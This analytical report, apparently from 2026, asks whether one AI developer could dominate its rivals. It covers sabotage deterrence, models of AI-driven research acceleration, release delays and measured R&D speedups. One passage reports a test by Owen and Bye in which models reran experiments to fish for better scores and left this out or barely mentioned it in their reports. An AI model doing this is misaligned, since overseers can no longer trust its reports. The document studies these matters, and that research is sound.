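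An AI might instead persuade people to give it or its owner power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that many tests of persuasion require little sacrifice from the person being persuaded. In one, people decided whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Such tests don't show whether an AI could talk an officer into treason. Alexander and colleagues, by contrast, expect superintelligent AI to be good at influencing bureaucracies.

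Persuasion could get around nuclear deterrence if a company used it on its own government. A government cannot usefully aim its missiles at a company in its own capital, so a company that gained control of that government by lobbying or blackmail, as Kokotajlo imagined, would not face nuclear retaliation. It would then control one great power but would still have to deal with the others' nuclear weapons.

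### Rivals may act first

A rival that expects to lose its security can act before the leader finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will threaten to sabotage any project that might give another country sole control of superintelligence. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or their power supplies.

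Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a lead that would win any fight short of nuclear war from a strategic monopoly, which would also defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival might not be able to tell which one the leader was close to, and might attack to prevent either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the basic claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI into an advantage nobody could overcome.

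Delaney divides the argument into three claims, taking the United States as leader and China as the rival, and gives a rough probability for each:

| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

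Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Delaney thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but that China might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. Delaney adds that China might also hold back because it fears American retaliation, expects to catch up without a fight, or has no obvious moment to strike. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single event, an AI project can add computing power a little at a time, so a rival may never see a step that seems worth a war.

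The shape of progress also affects the incentive to attack. Pruet and colleagues compare AI that improves gently as its developers spend more with AI that improves abruptly. In the gentle case, the weaker country loses little by waiting and would suffer from a war, so it has little reason to strike. In the abrupt case, it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than striking. If progress is steep but smooth, the weaker country could decide either way, depending on how much it expects to lose in the months it needs to respond.

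Sabotage may become harder as leaders protect their projects. A leader could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites, though Delaney notes that this would take money and time, and the rival might catch up in the meantime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Deterrence would then be dangerously unstable, because the rival would have no milder way to show that it was serious.

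### What a rival can see

Rivals can act first only if they know that somebody is pulling ahead. A developer that releases one system a year gives the public a clear look at its progress only once a year, and by the eleventh month that information is badly out of date. If progress is steep, the developer could pass the point at which a rival would have attacked without any released product showing it, so secrecy makes *N* larger in the inequality.

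Governments can learn about a rival's AI from spies as well as from public releases. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks American companies probably cannot keep its spies out. A takeoff lasting months or years would give those spies time to report. But a rival could have an accurate account of the leader's system and still not believe that it was dangerous. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

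Pruet and colleagues worry about discoveries that an AI makes entirely inside a data centre. Past weapons programmes needed test sites and large workforces, which gave other countries some warning. A new method of breaking codes might give no such warning. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before outside researchers published their own version.

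Long intervals between releases could also provoke the attack the leader hopes to avoid. If a rival government has poor intelligence and sees the leader's public system improve by a year's worth of steep progress in one day, it may think that AI has started to improve abruptly and wonder what else the leader has in reserve. More frequent releases would give the rival more reason to believe it still had time.

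A leader that wanted to dominate by threats would have to give up some secrecy, because rivals would not surrender to a weapon they did not know about. Rivals could learn much of the rest from its hardware, since they could see thousands of new satellites going into orbit even if they might miss a training run. Secrecy therefore helps most with cyberattacks and persuasion, where the leader could act before building anything a rival could see.

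## How steep progress is near human level

A lead of a few months gives one project little power over another unless AI improves a great deal in those months. People who expected such fast improvement near human level first argued from biology, and later from what might happen once AI does AI research. In 2026 the leading companies began publishing figures that can be used to test parts of the argument about AI research.

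### Apes, ordinary scientists and great ones

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If the main difference is the brain, which is about three times as large in humans, then a modest increase in hardware produced an enormous increase in ability. AI Impacts, which sets out this argument in order to assess it, adds that brain size also correlates with intelligence among people, and that fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in a few skills, such as inventing new theories in physics. If AI follows the same pattern, modest improvements could take it from the level of an ape to that of an ordinary scientist and then a genius.

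AI Impacts replies that evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, rather than selecting for the things humans excel at. Judged by short-term success, humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. Being slightly better at physics did not help chimpanzees have more offspring, but AI developers do reward such improvements, so they should be able to build the intermediate minds that evolution skipped, including some with hardware equivalent to a chimpanzee's and somewhat worse versions of human skills. Humans may also owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets groups keep and share what their members invent.

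In a separate answer to the point about brain size, AI Impacts argues that if adding hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they neared human level, and there would be no easy improvements left to make.

The history of language models supports both sides. OpenAI's GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3, which was close to a scaled-up copy of it, could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. So adding computing power and data brought new abilities. But GPT-3 was the kind of half-competent, humanlike system that AI Impacts' reply implies people could build, and no developer went straight from incoherent text to genius-level AI.

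The biological argument is weakest as evidence of how quickly AI will improve. At most it shows that ability rises steeply with brain size, but a developer's rivals care how much it rises per month. That rate depends on how fast developers can add hardware and improve their methods, and therefore on whether AI speeds up the work.

AI Impacts was not persuaded that it would, because feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. It said it would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

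### When AI does the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) built such a model for the research organisation Forethought. They asked what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the world's stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. All further progress would then have to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods, data and tools.

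Suppose a single AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling is harder and takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but the problems get harder faster than it grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fizzles out.

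Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Those doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then.

Although research gets harder, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

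Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, counting all the work anyone has ever done in the field. To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AIs are there to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

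2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold (5 doublings) | Time to improve about 1,000-fold (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 31 months | 85 years |
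| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

The value of *r* matters enormously in the long run but much less at the start. Even with *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson estimate that this roughly matches how fast the best AI was improving in 2025 from software and hardware combined, but the systems improving at this pace would already be able to do all AI research.

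A fizzle could therefore still give the leader a large advantage for a short time. Suppose two projects automate their research three months apart, and each project's software then improves along the same path, with the first doubling taking one month. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's software is about five times as good as the follower's when the follower starts, but only 1.7 times as good nine months later. If *r* is 1, the leader's software stays eight times as good. If *r* is above 1, the ratio grows until the leader runs into some limit.

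The one-month starting point is a guess, and it matters at least as much as *r* in those first months. Eth and Davidson estimate that by 2025 software efficiency was doubling about every six months, a compromise between two figures for language models. The computing power needed to train a model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months, and the cost of running one had been halving about every 3.6 months. They suppose that a company able to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it as researchers, which might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

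They also say it might not, at least at first, because the first systems able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. The model also treats ten researchers working for a month as equal to one working for ten months, but in practice people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for this duplication would bring the results in every other row of the table closer to those in the middle row.

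### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over software research, because humans have been improving software for decades. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which makes *r* about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating that estimate especially cautiously. The other estimates they use come from Epoch AI.

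| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put most weight on the estimate for image recognition, which resembles current AI more than chess programs or logic solvers do. Even this estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could be above or below 1. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field, but the average author may have become better or worse over the decade. It also measured training efficiency, whereas the feedback loop depends more directly on how efficiently the systems run. Early work at Epoch AI suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

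Two adjustments then raise the estimate. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double *r*. Software research also produces abilities that no earlier system had, which efficiency figures leave out, and counting these might double *r* again. With both adjustments, Eth and Davidson estimate 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because the hardware in their scenario is fixed. They give a 30 to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating under these conditions if no one acted to slow it.

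A range of 0.5 to 2 covers almost every possible view of how steep progress would be. At 0.5, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years, and at 2 it takes a little over three months. The adjustments are also judgments rather than measurements, and they are large compared with the distance between the estimates and 1. AI Impacts complained that nobody had given a specific reason to expect this feedback loop to be unusual. The historical data provide one, because in most of the fields above, researchers got more than one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of effort.

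Returns must eventually fall, since there is a limit to what a given computer can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human level. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while developers in 2025 were training their largest systems with nearly 10^26. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth as many operations as those systems, so training efficiency could double six or seven times before it even matched the brain's.

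### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computers to run the experiments that test their ideas. The historical estimates of *r* come from years when the computing power used for the largest systems was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra hardware.

A simple model of this makes research output proportional to the number of AI researchers raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, a hundred times as many researchers do a hundred times as much research. If *a* is one half, they do ten times as much, because they spend much of their time waiting for computers. If the speed of experiments alone limits research, *a* is zero and extra researchers add nothing. In this model, progress accelerates only when *a* × *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson do not use this formula, but their cut from 1–4 to 0.5–2 has the same effect as setting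 *a* to one half.

They describe several ways round the shortage. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could also plan each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before it started and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. However, experiments may have to grow with the systems they are meant to improve. If the best model were the size of GPT-12, testing an idea on a GPT-3 might reveal very little.

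OpenAI's own figures don't show how much limited computing power slows research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record may owe as much to new hardware as to AI assistance. The company expects computing power to hold research back more as other obstacles disappear.

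*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can get more out of a fixed supply of computing power. It tested AI models on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the practical work, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. The standard was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

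If the trend was regular, the best models were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December and overtook them in the summer. On this one skill, AI went from well below the best humans to well above them in about ten months. This is the clearest measurement so far of a steep curve near human level, and the skill is directly relevant to the shortage of computing power.

The trend covers only eight tasks and less than a year. Choosing experiments well is also worth less if the AI carries them out badly. Even a perfect choice of experiments has to include some, so improvement has a limit, and the trend does not show how far away that limit is.

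### The time needed to train a new system

The largest training runs take months. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes that long to train, then faster research would leave the researchers waiting for the next system.

Developers could spend some of their gains on shorter runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of software that makes training 30 times more efficient. A developer could use this to train the next system in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into it. If each run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs can never exceed

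length of the first run ÷ (1 − *k*).

If the first training run takes two months, total training time approaches 20 months when each run is 10% shorter than the last, and eight months when each is 25% shorter. Training therefore delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, as long as developers can keep shortening their runs while *r* stays above 1. Davidson separately estimated that training would make the path from the first fully automated research to greatly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

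Developers may have other ways to avoid the wait. They can improve a finished system with better tools, better instructions or a short period of extra training. They also have some choice over how long a training run lasts, and a company whose systems became outdated within weeks would have good reason to choose shorter runs.

Long training runs slow progress on average but also make it less even. If research doubles software quality every month and a run takes two months, each new system is about four times as good as the one it replaces, even inside the company that built it.

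### Why progress might speed up before AI can do everything

Research need not wait for complete automation to accelerate. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work at no cost in time, and people divide themselves among the tasks that are left. The most they can speed up is

1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

Automating half the work at most doubles the pace, while automating 90% allows up to ten times the pace and 95% up to twenty times. Eth and Davidson similarly note that once 95% of tasks are automated, the remaining 5% would get twenty times as much human attention as before. So even if the automated share rises smoothly, the pace can rise slowly for years and then very steeply near the end.

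Davidson's 2023 model depended partly on effects like this. In it, AI could go from doing a fifth of human work to all of it in under a year without any jump. The model is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's later work with Eth covers only software, and other forecasters have modelled the automation of AI research instead of work in general. A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published one such model in February (METR, 2026). It simplifies an earlier model, the AI Futures Model, and forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

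The formula gives an upper limit. Real research falls short of it because people have to check the AI's work, the AI's tasks take time and computing power, and extra people may not be able to speed up the remaining human tasks. But the formula explains why measurements halfway through the process can look modest and still be consistent with a steep curve later.

### What AI did for research in 2026

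By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in its research organisation worked. Before June they had worked fewer hours than the humans. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Hours worked are an input, however, and a poor measure of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring output. The company estimated how often agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

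| How long the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. This comparison between the rows is more useful than the doubling of the success rate, which doesn't mean that the AI became twice as capable. Another doubling would bring that rate to 92%, leaving little room for further increases.

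Part of that gain may have come from the researchers, since OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and people who have worked with agents for months learn which tasks to give them. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

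This unevenness affects how steep progress is, because once AI does the other tasks, the hardest ones limit its speed. Some of the hardest are probably decisions about what to study. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. By November, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff were still complaining about the agents' research judgment. When asked about some of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

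Anthropic instead estimated the share of its AI research and development led by its AI, Claude, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by the human time it would take, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If a quarter of the work had taken people no time, the formula above would allow a speedup of only about a third.

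None of these figures shows how much faster the resulting models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates this. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study. The team examined test results for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

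The estimate depends on how METR analysed the tests. Other ways of analysing them give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR had no control group and lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the central judgment that AI caused most of the speedup.

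Taken at face value, a pace 1.9 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of six months to a little over three. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would shorten it to one or two months, a speedup of three to six times. The comparison is rough because METR measured test scores, not efficiency, but it suggests that Anthropic had achieved part of that speedup. To estimate *r*, researchers would need several measurements of speed, not just one, and a record of how much human and AI effort went into each period. METR found no obvious obstacle to the acceleration continuing over the next year.

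Progress may also have sped up only on tasks that researchers can measure easily. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which models attempt unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

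Much AI research resembles programming, so an acceleration limited to programming and mathematics could still drive the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It would help less with military planning or gaining political influence, where nobody can check an answer in seconds.

### A test of original research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, and asked each to invent a new way of improving a trained model. They judged the results against a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

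Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5 achieved none. Both had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report barely mentioned the reruns and Sol's didn't mention them, so a person had to check everything the two models claimed.

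Newer models had probably read about the technique during training, but they still could not carry it out well enough to match the human result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

This result can be reconciled with *TasteVal*, where AI outdid the best human experts, because the two tests required the model to do different amounts of the research. In *TasteVal*, the model only had to choose and interpret experiments, which a separate agent ran. Owen and Bye left everything to the model, including reporting its results honestly. An AI may be better than any expert at one part of research and still be unable to finish a project, because the slowest part limits the whole process. Once AI improves enough at that part, research that had depended on people could soon be automated.

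Owen and Bye used only one invention as their standard, and the models they tested now have successors. They also found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Their result is good evidence that in autumn 2026 AI was far from automating its own research, but it does not show how long that will remain true.

### Forecasts

The people who forecast the shortest timelines in 2026 took the speedup as their main evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would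 beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Together, those two forecasts imply steep progress, with AI quite possibly going from replacing the best AI researchers to beating experts at nearly everything within about a year. But this forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. It should not count as separate confirmation of measurements like METR's, and it is subject to the same uncertainty about whether faster progress on tests carries over to less tidy work.

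A larger panel gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

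The panel answered before most of the measurements above existed, and its milestone is harder to reach because AI has to beat strong professionals in every such occupation. One difficult occupation could delay the date by years. A late date also gives little information about how steep progress is, because progress could be slow until the 2040s and then very steep, or steep in a few fields now and slow in the rest.

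The two forecasts could both be right. AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still need another two decades to master the last office job. A leader's research would then speed up long before its AI could do everything. Whether the leader could dominate a rival at that point would depend on whether its AI could already do the jobs a takeover requires.

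## How long AI systems are held back between releases

The earlier model of release schedules assumed six months between releases. In 2026 the leading American companies released new systems about three times as often. But they also held each system back for some time before releasing it, which leaves the public behind just as a long interval between releases does.

### Release dates since 2023

OpenAI has the most detailed public record. The table lists each model that OpenAI presented at launch as its best, or its best for some major kind of work. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *Changelog* (2026), and the latest from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

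| Year | Leading models | Days since the previous one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | 237 | 237 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | 189, 122, 84 | 132 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 84, 48, 113, 97, 29 | 74 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 56, 28, 50, 76, 56, 75 | 57 |

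The average interval fell from almost eight months to under two, but it stopped falling during 2026. The first three intervals of that year averaged 45 days, and the last three averaged 69 days. OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in stages for safety reasons, so the longer intervals do not show that its research slowed.

The result depends on which models are counted. Counting only whole-number generations gives intervals of 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. These intervals are much longer, but they also shrank.

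Anthropic's pattern is similar. It released Claude 3 in March 2024, almost eight months after Claude 2, with only a minor update in between. In 2026 its top public model was Fable 5 from 9 June, Fable 5.1 from 1 September (84 days later) and Fable 5.2 from 9 November (69 days later). Google has released whole-number generations about a year apart, with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. It released improved versions in between, such as Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. By November 2026 Anthropic was comparing its models with Gemini 4.

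AI capabilities can rise sharply even when releases are close together. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier. The score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a hard programming test, but only from 61.5% to 66.1% on a test of office work.

Some of these jumps look smaller once Anthropic's other models are included. Its cheaper Opus 5.5, already in use in October, scored 45.5% on the programming test, so customers had most of that improvement before Fable 5.2 came out. But Opus 5.5 scored only 21.3% on the freelance projects, and Fable 5.2 was a large improvement there. Rojas reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

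### What a release date leaves out

A company can release a system gradually, which a single release date doesn't show. GPT-5.3-Codex came out in OpenAI's own coding product on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI did not add it to its API, which other companies use to build on its models, until 24 February. For GPT-6 Astra, even the first date is unclear. OpenAI's changelog dates its API release to 3 September. The same day, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and API developers would get it "in the coming days". A week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described it as available in the API and in the company's work and coding products.

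New systems also arrive between releases of leading models. In the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released four cheaper models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. It also released GPT-6 Rosalind for life sciences and GPT-6 Cyber for security work, but only to users it had approved. From May, it repeatedly replaced the ordinary model behind ChatGPT without giving the new version a number. Most customers therefore see something closer to frequent small improvements than to a large one every few months, although the best available system changes only when a leading model comes out.

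The most important omission is the time before any outsider has access. Developers save and test usable versions of a model while they are still training it. OpenAI mentions on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped solve long-standing mathematics problems.

### From internal use to public release

The best-documented delay in 2026 is that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

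Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it, for cybersecurity only, to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software. The company said the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. It decided against general release, and noted that its safety policy had not required that decision.

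Anthropic began selling the public a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The wait was 15 weeks, counting from the first internal use.

A few other delays can be dated or given an upper limit:

| System | First sign that it existed | Public release | Delay |
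|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced its test scores on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as the newer Fable 5 | About 3.5 months |
| Fable 5.1 | Its training data ran to June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months |

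The last row is an inference from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which puts the model's knowledge cutoff in June. A model can't be finished before its newest training data exists, and training and testing take time after that, so Anthropic must have held the finished version for less than three months. It could still have had an earlier version with similar abilities.

Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and each involves a slightly different kind of delay. But they suggest that Kokotajlo's 2025 guess of three to nine months between developing a capability and announcing it was reasonable for older models and somewhat too long for 2026 models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it.

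The earlier model assumed that a released system contains all the progress made up to that day. To allow for the delay, let *h* be the number of months between internal use and public release. The public is then *h* months behind the developer just after a release and *h* + *T* months behind just before the next. The average gap is

*s*(*h* + *T*/2).

With Anthropic's 3.5-month delay for Mythos Preview and its recent intervals of about 2.5 months, the public would be between 3.5 and 6 months behind, and 4.75 on average. The six-month maximum is the same as in the original example, which had a six-month interval and no delay. At the average gap, insiders would have about 1.3 times the research output of someone using the public system if output doubled once a year, three times if it doubled every three months, and 27 times if it doubled every month.

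More frequent releases therefore cannot reduce the public's lag below the delay *h*. If Anthropic released a new model every day but kept each one to itself for 3.5 months first, its customers would still be 3.5 months behind. Neither *h* nor the interval *T* affects a rival laboratory that uses its own unreleased systems.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest models in two versions at once. Fable 5.2 is generally available, and Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and biology. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programs.

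When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question, an older and less capable model usually answers it. For most applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A customer can therefore use Anthropic's newest model for accounting but get a much older one for hacking. The model's two forms, Fable and Mythos, scored almost the same on scientific research tasks (74.6% and 75.3%), so the public loses very little outside the restricted fields.

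The restricted fields matter most to the question of domination, because developers hold back the abilities that would be most useful in a conflict. A customer who wanted to attack a computer network, or to study such attacks without joining a program, might wait far longer than the ten weeks between releases, and might never get access. Averages over all tasks don't show this longer wait.

But a restricted release also gives those abilities to people outside the company. Mythos Preview went to organisations that could repair the flaws it found. When Anthropic replaced it with Mythos 5 in June, the company worked with the US government to offer the new model first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's large business customers. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Astra to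 businesses at first so that they could fix weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

In these cases the developers used the delay to strengthen defences, whereas in Garfinkel's scenario a long wait leaves everyone outside the laboratory unprepared. But the protection reaches only those the developer chooses. A foreign government would gain little if none of the chosen organisations maintained its software, and it might reasonably worry about what those organisations now know.

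There was also a period when invited testers were the only people outside Anthropic who had the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, observes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself. It instead told the world about the model. A less scrupulous owner would have had at least six weeks to attack systems whose defenders had nothing comparable, and cyberattacks are one of the few uses of AI for which six weeks might be enough.

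### Results from unreleased systems

In the last three months of 2026, three companies published research by systems that the public could not use. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company took down three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

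On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on work by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems (The Record, 2026, *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Two days later Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided a team of AI agents that did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4 (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

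All three companies were getting valuable work out of systems they had not released, but none of the cases shows how long the public waited for those systems. OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 42 days after the manuscripts, so the wait was at least that long if the unreleased model was an early version of Astra. If the unreleased model was stronger than Astra, it had still not been released in December.

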